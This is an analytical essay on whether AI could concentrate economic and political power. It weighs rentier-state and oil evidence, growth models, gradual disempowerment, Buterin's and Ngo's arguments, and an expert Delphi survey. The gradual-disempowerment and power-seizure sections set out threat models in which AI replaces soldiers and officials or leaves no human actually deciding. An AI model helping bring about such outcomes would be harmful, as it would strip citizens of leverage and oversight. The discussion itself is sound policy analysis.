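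According to 80,000 Hours, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and few democracies have collapsed all the way into dictatorship. This is reassuring to the extent that it reflects things AI would leave in place, such as independent courts. But if the main reason is that plotters expect soldiers and officials to disobey, AI could weaken that protection by replacing them.

Safeguards against one group seizing power can also help another group seize it. For example, giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for the officials to do so.

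### States that live off AI revenue

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and relatively little from taxing its residents' work. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, argues that AI could put today's rich countries in a similar position. A government that taxes wages gains when people are healthy, educated and employed, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and run honest courts. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, that reason disappears.

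The essays argue that AI's effect could be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people in its army and civil service. They also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

It is less clear that AI would make governments rich. Imagine an economy with an output of 100, in which workers receive 60 and pay 40 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 20 percent. The government collects 32, three quarters of it from workers. AI then raises output to 130 and cuts the workers' share of output to 40 percent. With the same tax rates, revenue rises to 36.4, and the share of it paid by workers falls to 57 percent. The government depends less on workers, but its revenue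 has grown by only 14 percent while the economy has grown by 30 percent.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of the European Union, where capital is taxed less than labour. If public services have to keep up with the rest of the economy, automation leaves governments shorter of money, even though they collect more revenue.

Governments could raise taxes on capital, but AI profits are easier to move abroad than an oil field. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that gets its AI from a foreign multinational. The company reduces its taxable profit in that country by charging a licence fee and booking the income abroad. A tax on robots raises some money but misses most of the profit from AI. In the simulation, inequality was lowest when the government withheld tax on the income going abroad and gave the proceeds to its citizens.

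The intelligence curse therefore seems most likely in the few countries where AI companies report their profits. Other governments might lose tax revenue from wages without gaining much from AI, and would keep depending on whatever their people could still earn.

### What the oil states show

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed decades of research on whether oil wealth harms democracy and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

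The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, rather than comparing oil states with other countries. This helps to separate the effect of oil from possible older causes of autocracy, such as a country's history or region. Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited or been unaffected.

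Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effect appeared only around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. They also objected that the count of 45 countries did not compare oil states with others. Many oil states had moved somewhat towards democracy, but countries without oil had moved much further.

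Their explanation for the timing is that, until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers directly. If this is right, a valuable resource strengthens a ruler only when the ruler has access to the income. A country whose AI profits go to a foreign company would resemble an oil producer of the 1950s more than Saudi Arabia today.

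The reply seems convincing for autocracies, though nobody can test it with an experiment. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) reports considerable disagreement about how oil causes the harm. Oil money might let rulers keep taxes low, buy support or pay for repression. AI revenue could be used for all three, but AI would also change how many people a ruler needs for repression.

The evidence on existing democracies is mixed. Some of the studies that Ross reviewed in 2015 found that oil made them more stable, and others found no such effect. A third group found that it helped rich democracies with strong institutions and weakened other democracies. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service and a free press long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Van der Ploeg's *Natural Resources* (2011) names Botswana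 as another success. In 2024, voters there removed the party that had governed since independence, despite the country's dependence on diamonds.

Norway is only partly reassuring, because about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the state still needs teachers, soldiers and tax officials. No country has yet had both an oil state's income and an automated workforce.

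Oil money doesn't always leave ordinary people poor, even under a dictator. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had autocrats who ruled for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

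Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share oil revenue with their people when they fear a revolt. If so, AI surveillance and automated police could weaken the threat that led Oman's rulers to pay for clinics and schools.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate the second reason because every society so far has needed people to run it.

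In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. If AI replaces workers, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what those workers want. Companies that gain from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect people's incomes. A manager or minister who insists that humans make the decisions may lose to a faster rival, so each step towards relying on AI can make sense to the person who takes it.

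Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Citizens might be much richer than today and still have little effect on policy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

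Gradual disempowerment could happen without concentrating power in a few people. The owners of AI companies might end up in charge, but they might also follow their systems' advice without understanding it, so that no human was really deciding. This danger would differ from a dictatorship because there would be no ruler to remove.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that an automated system kept Australian ministers from seeing the harm caused by their Robodebt scheme, and that a human bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints. From 2016, the scheme used a simple automated calculation to claim money back from people on benefits. It spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, so someone who earned $26,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The recipient then had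 to prove that the debt was wrong.

But the government abandoned the method in late 2019 after a legal challenge, and later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, followed. The scheme shows that automation can make it harder for people to object. It also shows that courts can correct the damage, though here that took more than three years.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which society slides towards disaster with little opposition and every feedback loop makes things worse. Past technologies have provoked strikes, laws and political movements that changed how people used them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of powerful AI to cause major conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

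That criticism makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would be weak because people would be losing economic, cultural and political influence at the same time. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a scenario in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences. This seems a reasonable way to treat the more extreme versions of gradual disempowerment too.

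### How a short lead could grow

AI might also reduce a country's or company's dependence on outsiders, such as allies and trading partners, if it became much richer than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a small model of how this could happen. Suppose output at time t is

output = e^(t^n)

where e is about 2.718 and n determines whether growth speeds up. If n is 1, output grows by the same percentage in every period. If n is 2, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

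Now suppose a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, but 0.5 units of time later. When n is 1, the leader always has e^0.5 = 1.65 times as much output. When n is 2,

leader's output / follower's output = e^(t² − (t − 0.5)²) = e^(t − 0.25)

so the gap widens even though the delay never changes.

| Time since the leader started | Ratio if n = 1 | Leader's output if n = 2 | Follower's output if n = 2 | Ratio if n = 2 |
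|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 8,103 | 518 | 15.6 |

The paper's example has a lead of 1 and measures time from the follower's start. The leader has about 20 times the follower's output at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on growth continuing to speed up. The world's AI computing capacity, however, has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2022, which corresponds to n = 1. Any physical limit on output would also let the follower catch up. If neither side's output could exceed 1,000, the leader would have at most about 11 times the follower's output, at the moment it reached the limit, and the follower would catch up half a unit of time later.

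The model also leaves out copying, trade and theft of secrets. Followers usually learn from leaders, which shortens the delay. But when n is 2, they have to learn quickly just to stop the gap from widening. To hold the ratio at 2.1 until t = 3, the follower would have to cut its delay from 0.5 to about 0.13. Finally, the model treats the leader as a single actor, but a country could become 15 times richer than its rivals and still have voters, courts and competing companies.

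### Objections and replies

Some people expect democratic values to survive even if rulers no longer need people economically. Governments already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The spread of democracy after 1975 gives this view some support. Great powers no longer mobilised huge armies by then, so political rights do not simply follow a state's need for soldiers.

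Pensioners are a limited precedent, however, because most voters are still workers who expect to draw a pension themselves. No democracy has yet had an economy that needs hardly any of its voters. Votes also have force only if officials and soldiers accept the result, and AI might replace both. Even in a sincere democracy, elections every few years may come too late to influence the most important decisions if AI advances fast enough, as 80,000 Hours points out.

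Governments could prevent poverty by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This would do less to preserve people's leverage over their rulers, because a government that provides most of its citizens' income could threaten to stop paying it. Giving people shares in AI companies, or a legally enforceable right to the payments, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

Voters may also not demand redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research linking exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, which often do not favour wider welfare payments. *Position* argues that governments should pass AI taxes now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That is sensible if the rest of its argument is right, because abolishing a tax that already funds popular payments would be harder than breaking a promise to introduce one.

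Another objection is that armed forces change slowly. The Pentagon signed the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. At that pace, rulers would still need soldiers, who can refuse orders, long after AI could replace them. But armed forces can change much faster in wartime. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, though people still piloted most of them. 80,000 Hours warns that competition between great powers could lead them to deploy AI too hastily. Rulers also depend on tax offices and other civilian agencies, which could automate much of their work with ordinary software.

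Competition between AI developers protects against some of these dangers better than others. If several companies have similar models, none can easily overpower the rest, and citizens, courts and journalists can use AI too. But competition doesn't preserve workers' leverage, because a government that can buy AI systems to replace tax officials needs fewer officials, whichever company it buys from.

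Competition can weaken an AI developer's refusal to cooperate with a government, because the government can turn to another supplier unless the others refuse too. For example, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon during Anthropic's dispute over military use.

### Jobs and AI use in late 2026

Large organisations still need many people. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), though hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month in total. The count is rough, since a company can blame AI for cuts it would have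 made anyway, or use AI to replace departing workers without announcing it.

Goldman sees AI reducing jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. But it also estimates that construction linked to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend implied, more than all the layoffs Goldman counted.

Many people use AI without relying on it heavily. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it daily. According to the Fortune article, a quarter of businesses use AI, up from 18 percent around the start of the year. These figures are consistent with AI helping with many tasks but not replacing most workers so far.

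However, workers could lose leverage before the loss shows up in job figures. If an employer could replace strikers with AI within a week, the strikers would have less bargaining power even if nobody lost a job. National employment data also contain little information about the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal to cooperate matters most to a ruler.

Tax revenue is a more direct test of the intelligence curse. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied more than four fifths of American federal revenue in 2024, although some of that was tax on investments. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at roughly $67 billion a year. If the government took all of it, it would cover about 1 percent of federal spending.

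## Whether the postwar record can predict the effects of AI

Postwar trends point in different directions and some have reversed, so extending them is a poor way to predict the effects of AI. The record is more useful for identifying what has limited large organisations, and so what AI would have to change. Forecasts of extreme concentration of power mostly depend on AI removing those limits or breaking with the past altogether.

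### Three inferences

| Inference | Claim | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Large organisations have gained, so they will gain more | They gained in the respect that matters, and the causes will continue |
| Removal of limits | Something held large organisations back, and AI removes it | The limit was real, AI weakens it, and nothing else takes its place |
| Discontinuity | AI is so different that the past is little guide | AI replaces most human work or speeds up its own development enough for early leads to last |

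A long, stable record can support a forecast of no change, but it can also be evidence of a limit that AI might remove. Suppose a state has employed 10,000 inspectors for eighty years because it can't supervise any more. Extrapolating from that record gives 10,000 next year too. But if AI makes supervision easy, the number could rise quickly.

### Extending the trends

The best series for extrapolation comes from Bichler and Nitzan. In their figures, which Fix reproduces, the share of American corporate profits going to the 100 most valuable companies has trended upwards since 1950, as has the share going to the top 500. Sales have also become more concentrated, but slowly. The share going to the top 1 percent of American corporations rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018, about a third of a percentage point a year. At that pace, the share would reach 90 percent in another thirty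 years, still divided among tens of thousands of firms.

Extrapolating from other series gives different predictions. Government spending in rich countries has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 1980, apart from crises. The United States, the largest economy, produced about 40 percent of world output in 1960 at market exchange rates and produces about a quarter now.

A forecast for democracy depends on the starting year. The share of people living in democracies fell from half in 2005 to 26 percent in 2025, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero before 2050. A line from 1975, when the share was 21 percent, rises slightly. Extrapolation therefore supports a modest forecast about big companies' sales and profits, but it is little help in predicting how many people will control those companies.

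### Buterin's balance of power

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Balance of power* (December 2025) that the limits on the growth of large organisations are weakening. He fears governments, businesses and mass movements, though all three also do useful things. Economies of scale let an organisation with twice the resources of a rival make more than twice the progress, so its lead should keep growing. In the past, this was limited because large organisations were clumsy and their knowledge spread as employees changed jobs and rivals copied products. Buterin thinks automation is now making large organisations less clumsy, while proprietary software lets a company sell the use of a product without letting customers study or change it.

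A small change in how quickly rivals copy a leader can determine whether its advantage grows or shrinks. Suppose scale widens the advantage by 3 percent a year and copying narrows it by 4 percent. A leader that starts with twice its rival's resources has about 1.3 times as much after 35 years. If copying narrows the advantage by only 1 percent a year, the leader ends up with about four times as much.

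The evidence for Buterin's empirical claims is mixed. Large firms have taken a growing share of sales without a growing share of jobs, which fits the idea that automation helps them expand. But individual firms still often lose their places at the top. Knowledge of how to build AI also still spreads quickly, since open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, though control over chips and data centres spreads much more slowly.

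Buterin proposes spreading technology deliberately, for example by requiring common standards, as the European Union did with phone chargers, and by encouraging tools that work with a dominant platform without its owner's permission. These measures could be worthwhile even if he exaggerates how far the frictions have weakened, because they make it easier for customers to leave. They could also do harm if they spread a dangerous ability, whether or not he is right about the frictions. And a government needs considerable power to force companies to share their technology.

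### Whether the limits were real

Vincent and colleagues apply the same kind of argument to capital. Bigger pools of money did not always earn better returns in the past, and small hedge funds sometimes beat large ones. They expect AI to give bigger pools a consistent advantage, because it makes information easier to exploit and capital more important. Investors might then combine their money and hand decisions to a few people or AI systems, whose profits would attract still more money. Researchers could test the prediction about returns by checking whether the largest funds start to outperform consistently.

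Railways are a good precedent for predicting a technology's effects from the limits it removes. Someone who knew that food supplies limited the size of armies could have predicted the mass armies that trains made possible, which extending the earlier trend in army size would have missed. But armies later shrank again, so removing a limit may not have a permanent effect.

The postwar record can't predict the effects of AI if the limit on growth was something AI doesn't affect. Government spending probably levelled off around 1980 because voters resisted higher taxes and ideas about the state changed, and cheaper administration wouldn't remove either obstacle. AI is more likely to weaken the limits on repression, because secret police needed huge staffs and coup leaders needed soldiers. It could therefore matter a great deal for repression even if government spending stayed the same share of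 the economy.

### Ngo's two forces

Richard Ngo's figures on American government, which turned out to be partly wrong, were part of a larger model with two forces. The first is technology, which greatly increases the returns to talent. An engineer at Google can make a change that reaches a billion people, and an exceptional founder can make more than $100 billion. The second is bureaucracy, which keeps expanding and makes it harder to get things done.

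Ngo uses the two forces to explain a split among people who worry about AI. Some are most concerned about the power of talented individuals and small groups. They want central control because they fear anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon. Others are most concerned about bureaucracy and want decentralisation, fearing that officials or companies will control everyone's AI. Ngo thinks both groups have a point, and compares addressing both fears to writing a constitution, which has to prevent both chaos and tyranny.

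The evidence for the first force is uneven. Ngo cites a chart in which the telephone took about 75 years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took about two months. But telephone companies had to run wires to people's homes, whereas OpenAI could use phones and computers that people already owned. Ngo's other evidence, that each extra IQ point added roughly twice as much income in a recent cohort as in an older one, bears more directly on the claim.

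One of Ngo's arguments about regulation also fails. The American economy grew by about 55 percent between 2000 and 2022 and the EU's by about 35 percent, and Ngo blamed regulation for the difference. A reader replied that the population had grown by about 20 percent in the United States and 5 percent in the EU. Output per person therefore grew by about 29 percent in both places (1.55 / 1.20 and 1.35 / 1.05 are both about 1.29). Catching up by poorer eastern members raised the EU's figure, but population growth accounts for most of the gap that Ngo wanted to explain.

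If bureaucracy is expanding more slowly than Ngo thought, the model no longer shows a long trend towards central control that AI would accelerate. There is still reason to fear concentration of power, because central control of a country's AI would be dangerous even if government had not grown for fifty years. Ngo's explanation of why people disagree may also still hold, since people can fear bureaucracy whether or not it is growing. Ngo presented the model as speculative and invited corrections.

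### Powers that states rarely use

Schubert (2023), in *Crises reveal centralisation*, argues that peacetime measures understate the power of governments. People tend to judge power by official, visible actions in normal times, and by that standard companies and the world's nearly 200 countries look fairly independent. But weaker actors often avoid provoking stronger ones, so the stronger ones don't have to act visibly. Schubert thinks strong states hold back largely because of liberal ideas about individual freedom and national sovereignty, which they set aside when they feel threatened.

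The Second World War supports this. In May 1940 Britain's Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct people's labour and property. In February 1942 the American government halted civilian car production, and the car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Little in the peacetime statistics of the 1930s would have suggested that either government could do these things.

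Covid-19 is a more recent test. Government spending in the United States rose by 8.9 points of GDP between 2019 and 2020, partly because GDP fell, compared with a rise of 10.8 points between 1960 and 2017. Governments also closed businesses and ordered people to stay at home. Most governments later withdrew these measures, and spending shows only a weak ratchet. Neither fact counts against Schubert, because a state can keep a power it has stopped using.

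Crises also show the limits of government power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. In January 2022 it blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular tests. Emergency powers also depend on public cooperation. Wartime rationing and the first Covid lockdowns worked partly because most people accepted the reason for them, so they are better evidence of what a state can do with its people's help than of what rulers could do against their will. AI might make the biggest difference when people don't cooperate.

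Schubert predicts that the American government would step in if it saw a company's AI as a security threat, and that companies will try to prevent this by staying in close contact with officials. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic fits this prediction, though a judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures. Bremmer, by contrast, described a "technopolar" world in which a few technology companies share power with states, and SpaceX's control of satellite links in Ukraine fits that view.

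### If AI breaks with the past

80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect AI's effects to differ from the postwar pattern. Earlier machines automated one kind of work at a time, while AI could automate many at once. Printing helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines helped shift it from landowners to industrialists. But people who lost one kind of work could usually find another, and the new elites still needed workers.

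Grey and Segerie go further, claiming that AI's advantages compound as no earlier technology's did and steadily eliminate competition. The evidence so far does not show this, since developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and railways and telephone networks also gave early leaders advantages that grew with size. A lead could still become permanent if its holder used it to change the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a temporary leader might file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulation in its own favour.

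Someone who thinks AI makes the postwar record no guide to the future can't take comfort from the rarity of coups in mature democracies, or cite the rise of big companies as a warning. They would have to argue from how AI works and from early evidence of its effects. But the record is unlikely to become irrelevant all at once. Until AI can do nearly all the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the old limits will still apply to the work it can't do.

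### The case that AI disperses power

AI also makes individuals and small organisations more capable. Kim and colleagues found that solo founders' share of new digital products rose most in categories that had usually needed teams, such as business software and financial technology. Teams used AI more to improve the quality of their products.

The largest study of new firms, *AI as "Co-founder"*, used more than 12 million company registrations in China from 2021 to 2024. It divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release. The cells with AI patents gained about five extra firms each per quarter, or about 51,000 in total, which is 6 percent of all new registrations. The whole increase came from small firms, many of them started by first-time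 founders, while fewer large firms registered.

The result is more credible because the trend before ChatGPT's release was similar in both groups of cells, and because patents unrelated to AI had little effect. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the effect must have come through Chinese models, unofficial access or general excitement about AI. Some founders may also have registered in a cell with AI patents instead of a nearby one, which would make the national total too high. Registrations also only count firms when they start, and thousands of new small firms can coexist with a growing share of sales for the largest companies, as they did in the United States after 1950.

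Weaker states can gain too. Ukraine, which has hardly any large warships, used missiles and sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. People steered most of those weapons, but AI could make such tactics cheaper. A country that can't train a leading AI model can download a Chinese one. 80,000 Hours says AI might also help voters combine their preferences more directly and make governments more transparent.

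Whether this disperses power depends on relative gains. If AI makes a small firm three times as productive and a large one five times, the small firm falls further behind. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, points out that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but now have almost no access to computing on the scale of the leading companies. By contrast, *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, notes that the industry is highly innovative despite having only a few companies, and argues that some market power may encourage innovation by rewarding it.

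### When dispersal leads to central control

Dispersal could also provoke concentration. If AI made it cheap to build a weapon that could kill millions, the danger would grow with the number of people who had access to it. If each of n independent actors has a chance p of using such a weapon in a given year, then

chance that someone uses it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance is about 0.1 percent with nine actors and 63 percent with 10,000. Governments facing a 63 percent chance would probably restrict the most capable AI. As training became cheaper, they would have to monitor more people and computers to enforce the restriction, and they would need better AI than anyone they were policing.

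Schubert uses nuclear weapons as an example of powerful states limiting what others can do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Terrorism by a small group can also lead a state to grow. After 19 hijackers carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States expanded its surveillance powers and merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security.

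Governments could respond in other ways, such as controlling physical ingredients like made-to-order DNA, or investing in defences like vaccines and air filters. People who favour central control reply that defences would have to work against every cheap weapon that AI might design, and that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. These are good reasons to be cautious about releasing the most capable models, but they don't justify giving one government control of all AI. Rules could cover only the most dangerous abilities, with courts and legislatures supervising the enforcers.

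Buterin prefers to develop defensive technology faster. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he argues that places that are easy to defend, such as islands, tend to develop freer and more open societies than those where people must conquer or be conquered, such as the Mongolian steppe. This pattern has obvious exceptions, including Japan in the 1930s. The practical case for defensive technology is sounder, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold those in charge to account.

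### How far the world is from the forecasts

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Rose Hadshar observes that no country earns more than about a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1 percent. Walmart has the highest revenue of any company, at $680 billion, or about 0.6 percent of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Because most of that revenue pays for goods that other companies made, Walmart's share of world output is probably below 0.2 percent.

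A country could in theory outgrow all the others combined. A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as the rest of the world, so to reach half it has to triple its output relative to everyone else's. This takes about 55 years if its output grows 2 percent faster each year than the rest of the world's, under 12 years at 10 percent faster, and just over four years at 30 percent faster.

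Hadshar lists further obstacles. To pull permanently ahead of all other countries, a country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from leaking abroad. It would also have to accept the risk that a domestic faction might later pull ahead of the rest of the country in the same way.

AI companies are small by this measure but growing fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue is about $67 billion, or 0.06 percent of world GDP. It grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and if that rate somehow continued, it would pass 1 percent of world GDP in about two years. Hadshar notes that about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and suggests that a similar share could go to AI once it outperforms people at most tasks. AI suppliers would have to keep prices high for that to happen, and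 if they compete hard, customers will get much of the benefit.

Shares of output also measure resources, not control. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Hadshar describes a future in which elections, laws and strikes still exist but no longer restrain an elite that has the best AI. National income figures might not change if that happened. Forecasters mean different things by concentration of power. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some worry mainly about one person or a tiny group having unchecked power, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people having it. Some expect the threat to come from the head of an AI company, others from a head of state.

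### What the experts in the Delphi study expect

In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run between September and November 2025. Each expert rated up to 24 risks for the next five years, skipping any they didn't know about. Eighty listed power centralisation among their areas of expertise.

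Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 25 percent. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their average estimate fell to 11 percent. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from about 17 to 7 percent. One expert called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

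When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

The 18 percent includes outcomes less severe than a worldwide dictatorship. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and it counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or global democratic collapse. A loss that large is far more likely than the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

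At least one expert relied on a faulty extrapolation. To justify a severity rating, the expert wrote that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 had roughly quadrupled in five years, to 38 percent, but their share was already more than a quarter in 2020.
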